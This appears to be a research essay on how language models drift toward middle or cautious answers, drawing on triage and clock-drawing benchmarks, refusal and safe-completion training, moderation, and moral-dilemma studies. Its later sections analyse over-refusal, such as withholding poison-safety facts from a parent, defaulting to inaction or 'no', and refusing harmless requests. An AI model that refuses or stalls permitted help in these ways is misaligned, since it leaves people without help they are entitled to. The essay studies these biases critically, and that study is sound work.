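| Model | Wrong level | Average shift | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 40.6% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.4% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
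| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.0% | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3 | 63.3% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.0 | 65.8% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 60.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 59.9% | 0.15 | 0.18 |

If every error were one level too urgent, the average shift would equal the share of wrong levels. The two figures are close for Qwen and Grok, so most of their errors were probably in the cautious direction. GPT-5 Instant chose the wrong level for 60% of patients but had an average shift of only 0.15, so many of its errors must have cancelled out.

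A model with central tendency bias can still show a clear average shift, because the shift depends on the mix of patients. Suppose 10% of patients are emergencies who belong at levels 1 and 2, 50% belong at level 3, and 40% have minor complaints and belong at levels 4 and 5. A model that moves everyone outside level 3 one level closer to it under-triages every emergency. Its average shift is still 0.30 levels towards more urgent care, because patients with minor complaints outnumber the emergencies. Only accuracy at each level would show whether a model has this bias, and Nedos and colleagues do not report it.

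Claude Sonnet 4 was the study's best model at choosing hospital departments, but it did badly on the shock room and the fast-track service, which take patients according to severity rather than the affected organ. It sent many of these patients to internal medicine. Moving patients from both extremes of severity to an ordinary department resembles central tendency bias. However, internal medicine is a common destination rather than a middle level of urgency, so the model may have favoured the most familiar department.

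A model can also lean towards caution on one question and away from it on another. GPT-5 Instant rated patients slightly too urgent on average, yet it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians thought needed it.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with nurses on 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step came near the top of that range, and the researchers concluded that this kind of prompting mattered more than the model's design or size. When they repeated the test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases. Like careless guessing, such variation can resemble central tendency bias at the ends of the scale.

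A smaller study from Hong Kong shows the direction of errors more clearly. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested the model DeepSeek-V3 on 236 emergency visits. Two senior nurses relabelled each visit without seeing the original level, and a third settled their disagreements. With the five levels grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the model over-triaged 68 patients and under-triaged 4. Central tendency bias could explain some of that imbalance if few patients were immediate cases, but the under-triage rate was only 1.7%, so the model can have moved few patients down from the immediate level.

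The researchers then gave the model access to the local triage guidelines and a database of 3,000 past visits. Over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, while under-triage stayed about the same, at 1.3%. Changing only the decision threshold would normally reduce one error but increase the other. The extra material therefore probably helped the model distinguish urgent patients from less urgent ones, which suggests that caution alone did not cause the original over-triage.

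### The base-rate trap

Accuracy can make a useless triage system look good when most patients belong at one level. Suppose that of 100 patients, 2 belong at level 1, 8 at level 2, 60 at level 3, 25 at level 4 and 5 at level 5. A system that always answers 3 is right 60% of the time, but it misses all 10 emergencies at levels 1 and 2.

The table compares it with a cautious model that recognises 9 of the 10 emergencies and rates the other as level 3. This model also rates 26 level 3 patients as level 2, 15 level 4 patients as level 3, and 3 level 5 patients as level 4. The last row uses the same costs per level as the earlier triage examples.

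| Measure | Always level 3 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Within one level | 93% | 100% |
| Emergencies recognised | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False emergencies | 0 | 26 |
| Average of the five levels' accuracies | 20% | 65% |
| Weighted kappa | 0 | 0.66 |
| Total cost at 5 to 1 | 95 | 49 |

Accuracy favours the system that gives every patient the same answer. The share of emergencies recognised shows this problem most directly. Averaging the accuracy at each level also shows it, because rare levels then count as much as common ones. Weighted kappa gives no credit to a constant answer, but it can be high even when small errors are frequent. *Comment on Alquraini et al*, a letter, criticises a study of Saudi triage nurses that reported a kappa of 0.871 even though the nurses agreed on only 52% to 61% of patients at each level. An unweighted kappa cannot exceed the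 rate of exact agreement, so this one must have given credit for near misses.

None of these measures helps if the records contain too few emergencies. Lansiaux and colleagues (2026) report 90% exact agreement for a triage system based on a language model, but only 4 of their 657 cases were at the highest level. Missing all four would have lowered the agreement rate by less than one percentage point.

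This problem also appears in real data. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,057 recorded conversations between patients and triage nurses at three South Korean hospitals. They excluded patients at the two most urgent levels because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment. Of the remaining patients, 72.0% were at level 3, which the researchers counted as urgent, and the rest were at levels 4 and 5. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 73.8%, while calling every patient urgent would have scored 72.0%.

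Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 72.0%, but its errors were different. The reported rates imply that Flash missed about 244 urgent patients and raised 33 false alarms, while Pro missed about 69 and raised 227. If a missed urgent patient counts five times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total is about 1,250 for Flash and 570 for Pro. Rating every patient urgent would give a total of only 296. Among the patients each model rated non-urgent, the nurse had rated about 50% urgent, far above the 17% threshold for rating a patient urgent.

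Level 3 is the middle of the full scale, but it was the most cautious answer available in this test. A model might have favoured it because it was the middle level or because it reduced the risk of missing urgent patients. The results cannot show which explanation is correct, because the test contained no emergencies that such a model could have rated too low.

### Nurses and the middle level

Nurses may have a similar tendency. Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi (2018), in *Regression to Middle Effect May Threaten Validity of Triage Scales*, argue that level 3 feels safe to a nurse who is unsure. It suits a large share of patients and is only one level off for those who belong at level 2 or 4. On a five-level scale, a rating of 3 can also be wrong by at most two levels, while a rating of 1 or 5 can be wrong by four.

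The evidence comes from Korean hospital records, in which nurses had given level 3 to 59% of the patients who went on to a general ward and 58% of those who went home, so the level hardly distinguished the two groups. These figures do not show that level 3 was wrong, because a patient can need an urgent assessment and still be well enough to go home afterwards. The nurses distinguished the sickest patients better. Of those who went to intensive care, about 63% had been at level 1 or 2 and about 6% at level 4 or 5.

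*The effect of centrality bias on triage nurses in the emergency department* (Shlenger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by removing the middle option. In this randomised trial, one group of experienced nurses used the standard five-level Canadian scale and another used the same scale without level 3. Triage experts judged the nurses' accuracy. In two of three analyses, accuracy was much higher without level 3, at 68% compared with 49% in one and 43% in the other. The third found no significant difference.

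Part of the gain may come from the easier task, but guessing at random among four levels instead of five raises accuracy by only five percentage points. For patients at level 5, accuracy was 29% with the full scale and 67% without the middle level, which suggests that some of them had been placed in the middle level when it was available. For level 2, the figures were 13% and 75%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial analysed only 146 assessments, so the results for individual levels are tentative. It would be easy to run the same experiment on a language model, using thousands of patients.

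### Clear and disputed cases

Some apparent errors occur in cases where doctors disagree. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates these from clear cases. It contains 914 medical conversations, messages and written cases, all placed on the four-level scale from the ChatGPT Health test. The researchers converted existing labels for 247 cases. Five emergency physicians independently rated each of the other 667, and the researchers classed 217 of these as ambiguous because the ratings were too far apart.

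Twelve models each rated every case five times. The table shows results for 7 of the 12 on the 527 cases with one clear answer, using each model's most frequent rating for each case. It also shows the result of always answering D, the emergency department, because D was the correct answer for half of these cases.

| Model | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
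| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% |
| Always D | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0% |

Two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, came closest to favouring the middle. They made almost no errors on cases that belonged at C, because they chose C so often. Llama was wrong on 84.4% of the home-care cases. Linzmayer and colleagues describe both models as sending the large majority of A, B and D cases to C, but their overall figures for Llama rule this out for D, the emergencies. Llama under-triaged 81 of the 527 cases (15.4%). Even if all 81 were emergencies, it recognised at least 69% of the 262 emergencies. Its errors moved cases toward the middle from both ends of the scale, but much more often from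 the less urgent end.

The stronger models did not share this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 260 of the 262 emergencies and erred mostly towards more urgent care. GPT-5-mini erred mostly towards less urgent care and was wrong on only 13% of home-care cases, compared with 65% for ChatGPT Health, which ran on a version of the same model. These figures are only loosely comparable because ChatGPT Health had its own instructions, but AcuityBench has 77 home-care cases and the earlier test of ChatGPT Health had only four. When the models replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a level, all 12 over-triaged less and under-triaged more.

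The ambiguous cases are a better test of what models do when they are unsure. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91.2% of the cases, more than half of the pooled answers gave the same urgency level. The physicians' answers were similarly concentrated in only 8.3%. The models' answers were also 0.32 levels more urgent than the physicians' on average, so disagreement among physicians did not lead these models to give less urgent advice overall.

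Some of the upward shift in GPT-5.4's answers ends at C. The model chose C in 113 of the 217 cases, while the physicians' median was C in about 86, counting a case on the border between two levels as half a case for each. It chose B in 24 cases, compared with about 52 for the physicians, and D in 47, compared with about 40. Most of the extra Cs therefore seem to have replaced Bs. A model could produce this distribution because it is cautious but reluctant to send people to the emergency department, or because it favours C for some other reason.

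Another experiment changed the apparent uncertainty but not the patient descriptions. The researchers took 40 cases on which all the physicians had agreed, half at A and half at D, and told GPT-5.4 that a panel had disagreed about them. The model still gave the correct level for 18 of the 20 A cases and 14 of the 20 D cases. It chose C in seven of its eight errors. This is some evidence that doubt can move answers from both ends of the scale toward the middle, but the researchers did not report the model's answers to the same cases without the claimed disagreement, so some of the errors may have had other causes.

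### Scoring clock drawings

The most detailed evidence of central tendency bias on a clinical scale comes from the clock-drawing test, which assesses thinking and memory. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet to score 597 drawings from a long-running study of older Americans. The researchers chose about 100 drawings for each score, so no score was common enough to be a good default. They also trained several image-recognition systems on other drawings from the same study.

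GPT-5 was the most accurate language model, with an average error of 0.67 points. It came within one point of the clinicians' score for 92% of drawings, about the same as the best trained system (91%). At the ends of the scale, however, its ratings were often one point too close to the centre. Clinicians scored 97 drawings as 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of them a 1. They scored 100 drawings as 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of them a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 3 of those 100 drawings a 5. GPT-5 erred towards the centre in 34.0% of its ratings, compared with 25.6% for the best trained system.

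The models favoured scores of 1 and 4, so they were not simply choosing the midpoint. Blending the evidence with an average, as described earlier, would also produce different scores. If GPT-5 moved every score 40% of the way towards 2.5, a 0 would become 1 and a 5 would become 4, as in the results, but a 4 would become 3.4 and round down to 3. GPT-5 instead gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that belonged at 4. This looks more like a reluctance to use the end scores, combined with difficulty in telling good drawings apart.

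GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that clinicians rated 5, slightly fewer than the 26 it gave a 5 among those they rated 4. It therefore seems unable to distinguish a 4 from a 5 as the clinicians did. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that those 26 drawings show GPT-5 can award a 5, so its failure to do so for the best drawings must be a scoring habit and not a limit of perception. But a habit of marking down would still leave the better drawings with more top scores. Their explanation works better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings rated 0 and to only 2 of those rated 1. It could tell the two groups apart but needed too much evidence before giving a 0.

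The researchers tried adding 30 example drawings with their scores to the prompt, five for each level. They also tried removing all medical language, in case words such as "neuropsychology" were making the model cautious.

| GPT-5 prompt | Average error | Correct at 0 | Correct at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical language | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

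The examples improved scoring a great deal at the top of the scale but only slightly at the bottom. Removing the medical language made scoring at the top much worse, which is evidence against the idea that medical wording triggers the bias. GPT-5's scores for a separate set of drawings from Thailand were also pulled toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human ratings to avoid extreme scores, as people do. They did not test this, and their comparison with the trained systems cannot isolate this effect, because those systems had also been trained on thousands of scored clocks.

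The medical consequences depend on where the decision threshold lies. The researchers counted a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 does not cross that line, so the most common errors at the ends would not alter the screening result. The errors that did cross it were mostly false alarms:

| Model | Impaired drawings recognised | Intact drawings recognised |
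|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 31% |

A pull to the middle could produce these false alarms. The threshold lies above the midpoint of the scale, so moving scores toward the middle can make an intact drawing count as impaired, but should rarely make an impaired drawing count as intact. Scoring too harshly in general would have the same effect. If the threshold were below the midpoint, for example if only scores of 0 and 1 counted as impaired, a pull to the middle would cause missed cases instead.

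According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, models that grade text also tend to avoid extreme ratings, and their scores can change with the order of the scoring criteria or the labels given to the scores. Scores that change in this way partly reflect the format, and the value a model favours may change when the format does.

### Labels, beliefs and costs

A model can identify the same main uncertainty as an expert and still choose a different label. Linzmayer and colleagues asked an independent emergency physician to review 20 cases on which the original physicians had disagreed widely and GPT-5.4 had changed its answer after seeing their ratings. The reviewer rated GPT-5.4's description of the main uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case, but agreed with its final level of care in only 10. For a patient with pupils of different sizes after a head injury, the reviewer and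 the model agreed that the key question was whether the difference was new, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home. In a case of possible contact with a bat, they again agreed on the key question, but the reviewer chose home and the model chose the emergency department.

A model and a doctor may choose different levels because they assign different probabilities or because they disagree about how bad each error would be, and a single level doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that the model's reasoning is sound, either. A model that underestimates the probability of an emergency and overestimates how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm can choose the same level as a doctor who judges both correctly.

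The label may also be wrong. Two experienced physicians reviewed 50 of the Korean cases, with a third settling disagreements. They agreed with the nurse's level in 46 cases and chose a more urgent level in the other 4. A model that gave the physicians' answer in those four cases would have been penalized for over-triage. In Hong Kong, Wong and Wong used later events to identify 130 patients whose illness turned out to be serious. The nurses had originally detected 117 of them, while the model with access to guidelines and past cases detected 124. Later events are also an imperfect standard, because good early treatment can prevent a serious outcome and some patients deteriorate without warning.

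Mistakes in labels can create the appearance of central tendency bias. Suppose clinicians give 100 clock drawings a 5, but 20 of the drawings deserve a 4. A perfect rater would score those 20 lower than the clinicians did and would seem to be avoiding the top of the scale. The reverse would happen at the bottom. The systems trained on the clock drawings provide a partial check, because they were scored against the same labels and made fewer errors toward the middle. But they were trained to predict the clinicians' scores, including any consistent mistakes.

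Labels also reflect how much worse the people who assigned them consider a missed urgent patient than a false alarm. A nurse who sends doubtful patients to level 3 produces different labels from one who sends them to level 4, even if both make the same medical judgment. Lee and colleagues showed that a model's choices can easily shift in the same way. They gave the models one example for each level and told them to avoid under-triage when they were unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy hardly changed, from 73.8% to 73.5%, but its other reported scores imply that missed urgent patients fell from about 244 to about 80, while false alarms rose from 33 to about 200. If a missed urgent patient counts as five times as bad as a false alarm, that change cuts the total harm from both errors by roughly half.

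## Refusals, content moderation and the pull toward inaction

Language models also have to judge requests that might be harmful. A model can answer in full, refuse, or take a middle action, such as giving a partial answer, adding warnings to a full one, or asking what the person wants the information for. Similarly, a platform moderating content can leave a post up, remove it, or reduce its visibility. As in triage, a model that chooses the middle may have found the action with the best expected outcome, or it may only be avoiding the extremes.

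### When a middle action is worth taking

Answering a harmful request is the equivalent of missing a serious case, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, a full answer has an expected cost of p × cFN and a refusal has one of (1 − p) × cFP. Suppose a partial answer does a share a of the harm that a full answer would do, and loses a share b of the benefit. Its expected cost is

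a × p × cFN + b × (1 − p) × cFP

If a and b are both one half, the partial answer's loss is the average of the other two losses, so it can never be lower than both. It can be the lowest only if a + b is less than 1, so the partial answer must remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

The same formula applies to posts. At a cost ratio of 5 to 1, a platform that can only remove posts or leave them up should remove a post when p exceeds 0.17, as in triage. If reducing a post's visibility prevents 80% of the harm, and doing so to an acceptable post causes 30% as much damage as removing it, then reducing visibility is the best action when p is between 0.07 and 0.41. A model that often chooses "reduce visibility" may therefore be right, provided that this action really does have a larger share of removal's benefit than of its damage.

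Warnings and clarifying questions are also middle actions. A warning may prevent an accident, but it leaves all the information in place, so it does little to stop someone who means harm. A clarifying question is useful only if the reply helps separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A person with bad intentions can lie, and a person in an emergency may not have time to reply.

### When refusing does harm

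Suppose someone writes that a toddler has swallowed some paracetamol tablets and asks how many would be dangerous. Nearly everyone who sends this message is a frightened parent or carer, but the same figure could help someone who wants to poison a child. A refusal withholds the figure from the poisoner, who can find it elsewhere. The parent may also lose some of the hours in which treatment works best, especially if the child still looks well and the parent takes the refusal as a reason to wait.

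Refusing is therefore the most cautious action only against misuse. If the worst outcome is an untreated overdose, a refusal does nothing to prevent it. The best reply is probably a partial answer that tells the parent to call a poison centre or the emergency number immediately, without waiting for symptoms. It gives the parent most of what they need and the poisoner almost nothing, so both a and b are small. A reply that gave half the relevant facts and withheld the rest would also be a partial answer, but a much worse one.

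Developers recognise this kind of harm in their written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, included a commitment that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, reports that the "red-line principles", which include this commitment, are unchanged. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe and that the risks of too much caution are "just as real" as those of harm.

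### What developers tell models to do when in doubt

Neither company gives its models a ratio for weighing the harm of refusing against the harm of helping. Harms that are "just as real" may not be equally large, and the right balance will differ between a question about paracetamol and one about explosives. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It traces most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. This approach relies on the model's judgement in doubtful cases and so leaves the decision threshold implicit.

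OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". One of the current version's five core values is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A model needs some estimate of the odds to weigh consequences, but not to respect a firm boundary, which applies regardless.

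*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new guidance that favours several middle actions for ambiguous requests. The model should cover the plausible meanings if it can, ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. For example, the model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

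Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, this matters for middle actions, because a model can learn from easy examples to answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones without learning where the thresholds between them lie or what a good partial answer contains.

### From refusals to safe completions

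OpenAI had already changed how it trains models to handle such requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older method as teaching a model to classify each request as safe or unsafe, then comply or refuse. They illustrate its weakness with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one in a single sentence, so the outcome depended on the wording even though the information was equally dangerous.

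The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on how safe the answer is. Training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer if the request is harmless, general guidance alone if the subject is restricted, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives if the model cannot safely help even in part. For the first firework request, GPT-5 declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

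Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has a score of 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear refusal that suggests a safe alternative.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1, a partial answer 0.6, and a refusal with alternatives 0.4, and that the last two are perfectly safe. If the full answer is a severe violation, its reward is 0, and the partial answer has the highest reward at 0.6. If the full answer is a minor violation with a safety score of 0.8, its reward is 0.8, which is higher than the partial answer's. The reward can therefore favor a less safe answer when it is more helpful, although Yuan and colleagues describe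 the aim as helpfulness within strict safety limits.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can also favour a middle answer. If each added detail raised helpfulness by exactly as much as it lowered safety, the reward would be highest for an answer halfway between silence and full detail. Minimising expected cost would instead favour silence or full detail, because the cost of the halfway answer would be the average of theirs. The danger is smaller in practice if the safety score stays at 1 until an answer crosses a policy limit, because the best answer is then the most helpful one within the limit, whether or not it is the halfway one.

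### Unsafe answers and unhelpful refusals

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four responses to each. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training and otherwise resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. A language model graded the responses and sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request could serve either purpose.

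Human reviewers also judged pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's content policy, so their ratings reflect their own views of what is dangerous. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which reviewers found each model more helpful than the other in its pair, with ties making up the rest.

| Model | Safety training | Rated unsafe | Rated more helpful |
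|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | refusals | 13% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | safe completions | 10% | 53% |
| o3 | refusals | 15% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | safe completions | 10% | 56% |

These rates come from a sample of sensitive requests, and harmful answers will be much rarer in ordinary use. In the controlled pair, safety was only slightly better with the new method, but reviewers preferred its answers for helpfulness far more often.

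The results give less information about how often the models refused harmless requests, because the main measure was a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, so frequent refusals of harmless requests would lower the average. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised the average for harmless prompts by a small but statistically significant amount. The small increase suggests that unnecessary refusals were not very common before this training or that some remained after it.

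A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was as safe as the other and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. That gain could come from answering more harmless prompts or from writing more useful refusals to dangerous ones.

### Do partial answers follow the harm?

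A model that always compromised between answering fully and refusing would leave some useful detail out of its answers to harmless requests and reveal some dangerous detail in response to malicious ones. A model that adjusted its answers to the likely harm would do neither. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly, which is evidence against compromising on those prompts.

Results for malicious prompts were mostly similar. In the controlled pair, the model trained on safe completions was about as safe as the refusal-trained model, and its helpfulness score was more than one point higher. It could have gained this without giving away any of what the user asked for, because replacing a bare refusal with safety advice raises the graders' score from 1 to 2, and a concrete alternative that advances the user's goal can raise it to 3. However, safety got slightly worse on malicious prompts about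 illicit activities, as it would if the model sometimes revealed too much. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

Among unsafe responses to the biological prompts, 42.7% of o3's posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This large difference does not settle whether GPT-5 Thinking removes the most dangerous details first or makes every answer vaguer. Vaguer answers would also lower the share, because a vague answer to a dangerous question is less useful to an attacker.

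The two explanations are hardest to separate on dual-use prompts, because both predict partial answers. The best test would keep the request fixed and vary the evidence about who is asking and how much damage the answer could do. A model that weighs expected harm would give more detail as the chance or severity of misuse fell, while the level of detail would hardly change for a model that just picks a middle option.

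OpenAI's policy suggests its models should respond more to the severity of a potential harm than to its probability. Models should consider whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. They can give general information about how car thieves operate, but not a working guide. Intent matters mainly when it is explicit. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise provide. This design is reasonable when a model cannot check who is asking, but it means a licensed technician and a suspicious stranger may get the same partial answer.

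*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for improving refusals. It keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, but makes refusals explain the problem and suggest alternatives. Such a refusal can look like a middle action even though the model still withholds everything the user asked for. Counting polite or constructive replies would therefore be a poor way to measure how much a model hedges.

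### Severity labels in moderation

When moderating content, models may overuse the middle label, for example by reducing the visibility of both posts they should leave alone and posts they should remove. The experiments described here do not show whether this happens, because they do not compare moderation decisions with expert labels at each level of severity.

The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used a language model to grade unsafe answers on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combined the severity of the content with the likelihood of real harm. Bias toward the middle of the scale would probably shrink the difference between o3 and GPT-5 rather than create it. Human reviewers also found half as many clearly unsafe answers from GPT-5 as from o3, but this agreement on the overall result does not show how accurate the grader was at each level.

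A suitable moderation test would need to report errors at both ends of the severity scale, because overall accuracy can hide missed severe posts, as it hides missed emergencies in triage. It should also vary the removal threshold to check whether the errors come from the threshold or from trouble recognising severe posts.

### Doing nothing as the default

Some uncertain models may favour inaction over the middle action. In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI adopted a limited version of this preference by telling models to "default to inaction" when two of the highest-level principles conflict. These principles are mostly prohibitions, so doing nothing will often satisfy both, but not when one of them requires the model to help someone.

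Models also tend to favor inaction in ordinary moral questions. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. The models tested, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, are now old.

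One dilemma concerned a job that the person hates but that helps many people. The researchers changed the situation or its wording so that the altruistic choice meant either acting or doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time either way. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

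These figures could reflect two preferences of similar strength, one for altruism and one for inaction. The two would roughly cancel out when they conflict, but when both favor the same option, the model almost always chooses it. A preference for altruism alone cannot explain the difference, since the altruistic option was available both times. A preference for the middle cannot explain it either, because each dilemma had only two options.

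The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. A model with this bias can advise against leaving a meeting to help a roommate and also against staying in it. The researchers asked about an action and then about failing to take it, using situations based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the models' bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. In a study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the tendency to answer "no" in every model except GPT-4o.

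If every question asks whether to act, a bias towards "no" is easy to mistake for a bias towards inaction. Cheung and colleagues reduced this problem by reversing their questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could also change when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", so a fair test of inaction needs to vary the labels too.

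It is unclear what a preference for inaction would mean in triage. The model might favor the patient doing nothing, which means staying at home, or it might avoid committing itself, perhaps by sending the patient to a doctor who then makes the decision. The moral dilemmas tested advice about what a person should do, so they support only the prediction that the model would favor the patient doing nothing. ChatGPT Health's results go against that prediction, because it recommended staying at home much less often than it should have.

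### Choosing "no relation"

Models also tend to give the empty answer in relation extraction, a task with no moral content. The model reads a text and labels how two things in it are connected, for example as a company and its founder. *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (Aguda, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found that models often chose "no relation" when none of the available labels fit. They did this about twice as often as they invented a relation.

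This resembles the missing "today" level in the triage test, because the model may have understood the text but had no accurate way to answer. Answering "no relation" keeps false information out of a database but also hides a connection a person could have used. At the reported rates, the two kinds of error do equal total harm if an invented relation is twice as bad as a lost one. The researchers compared the labels with answers to less restrictive prompts and found that including the model's reasoning in the output could have preserved much of the lost information.

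Experiments that state a penalty for each wrong answer can test whether models abstain for good reason. The relation-labelling result cannot show this, because the models had no information about how harmful each error would be.

### Low ratings for both options

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) appears to offer broader evidence of caution. The researchers asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), and asked separately about the alternative, such as keeping to the current plan. Each model rated ten pairs of options ten times. Six of the seven had negative scores, which the researchers interpret as caution about acting.

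However, the score cannot show this. It is calculated as

score = rating for action + rating for inaction − 100

A model scores −20 whether it rates action at 60 and inaction at 20 or the reverse. A negative score means the two ratings have a low total, whichever option the model prefers. The table converts each score into the average of the two ratings.

| Model | Score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
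| Llama 3.3 70B | −69.6 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −60.3 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | −37.4 | 31 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | −24.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −18.5 | 41 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | −13.2 | 43 |
| Mistral Large | +5.5 | 53 |

Llama's average of 15 means it usually advised against both options. This is closer to the bias towards "no" than to a preference for inaction, but it could also be a reasonable response to the choices. In one pair, a council can approve a plan for bike lanes in its current form or postpone it for further study. A model might give both options a low rating because it prefers a middle action, such as approving an amended plan.

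The main part of the benchmark applies the same formula to probabilities, adding a model's estimates of success and failure and subtracting 100. All seven models had positive scores there, so their probabilities were high even though their recommendations were mostly weak. This suggests that a general habit of giving low numbers does not explain the recommendation scores.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The probability score fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. Cheung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may introduce or strengthen the bias towards "no". The probability score measures something other than that bias, but the split between Qwen and Llama is a reason to doubt that such training pushes every family of models in the same direction.

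Subtracting the inaction rating from the action rating would show which option each model prefers. Adding a compromise option to each pair would show whether the low ratings came from reluctance to recommend anything or from a preference for a compromise.

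## Experiments that state what each error costs

Most tests of language models don't specify how bad each kind of error would be. Some researchers specify this in the prompt. They keep the question fixed, change the points for a right or wrong answer, and check whether the model changes its action when a different one has the highest expected score.

### When abstaining becomes the better choice

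Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. As with the triage threshold, with λ as the cost ratio, the model should answer only if its chance of being right, c, is high enough:

c > λ / (1 + λ)

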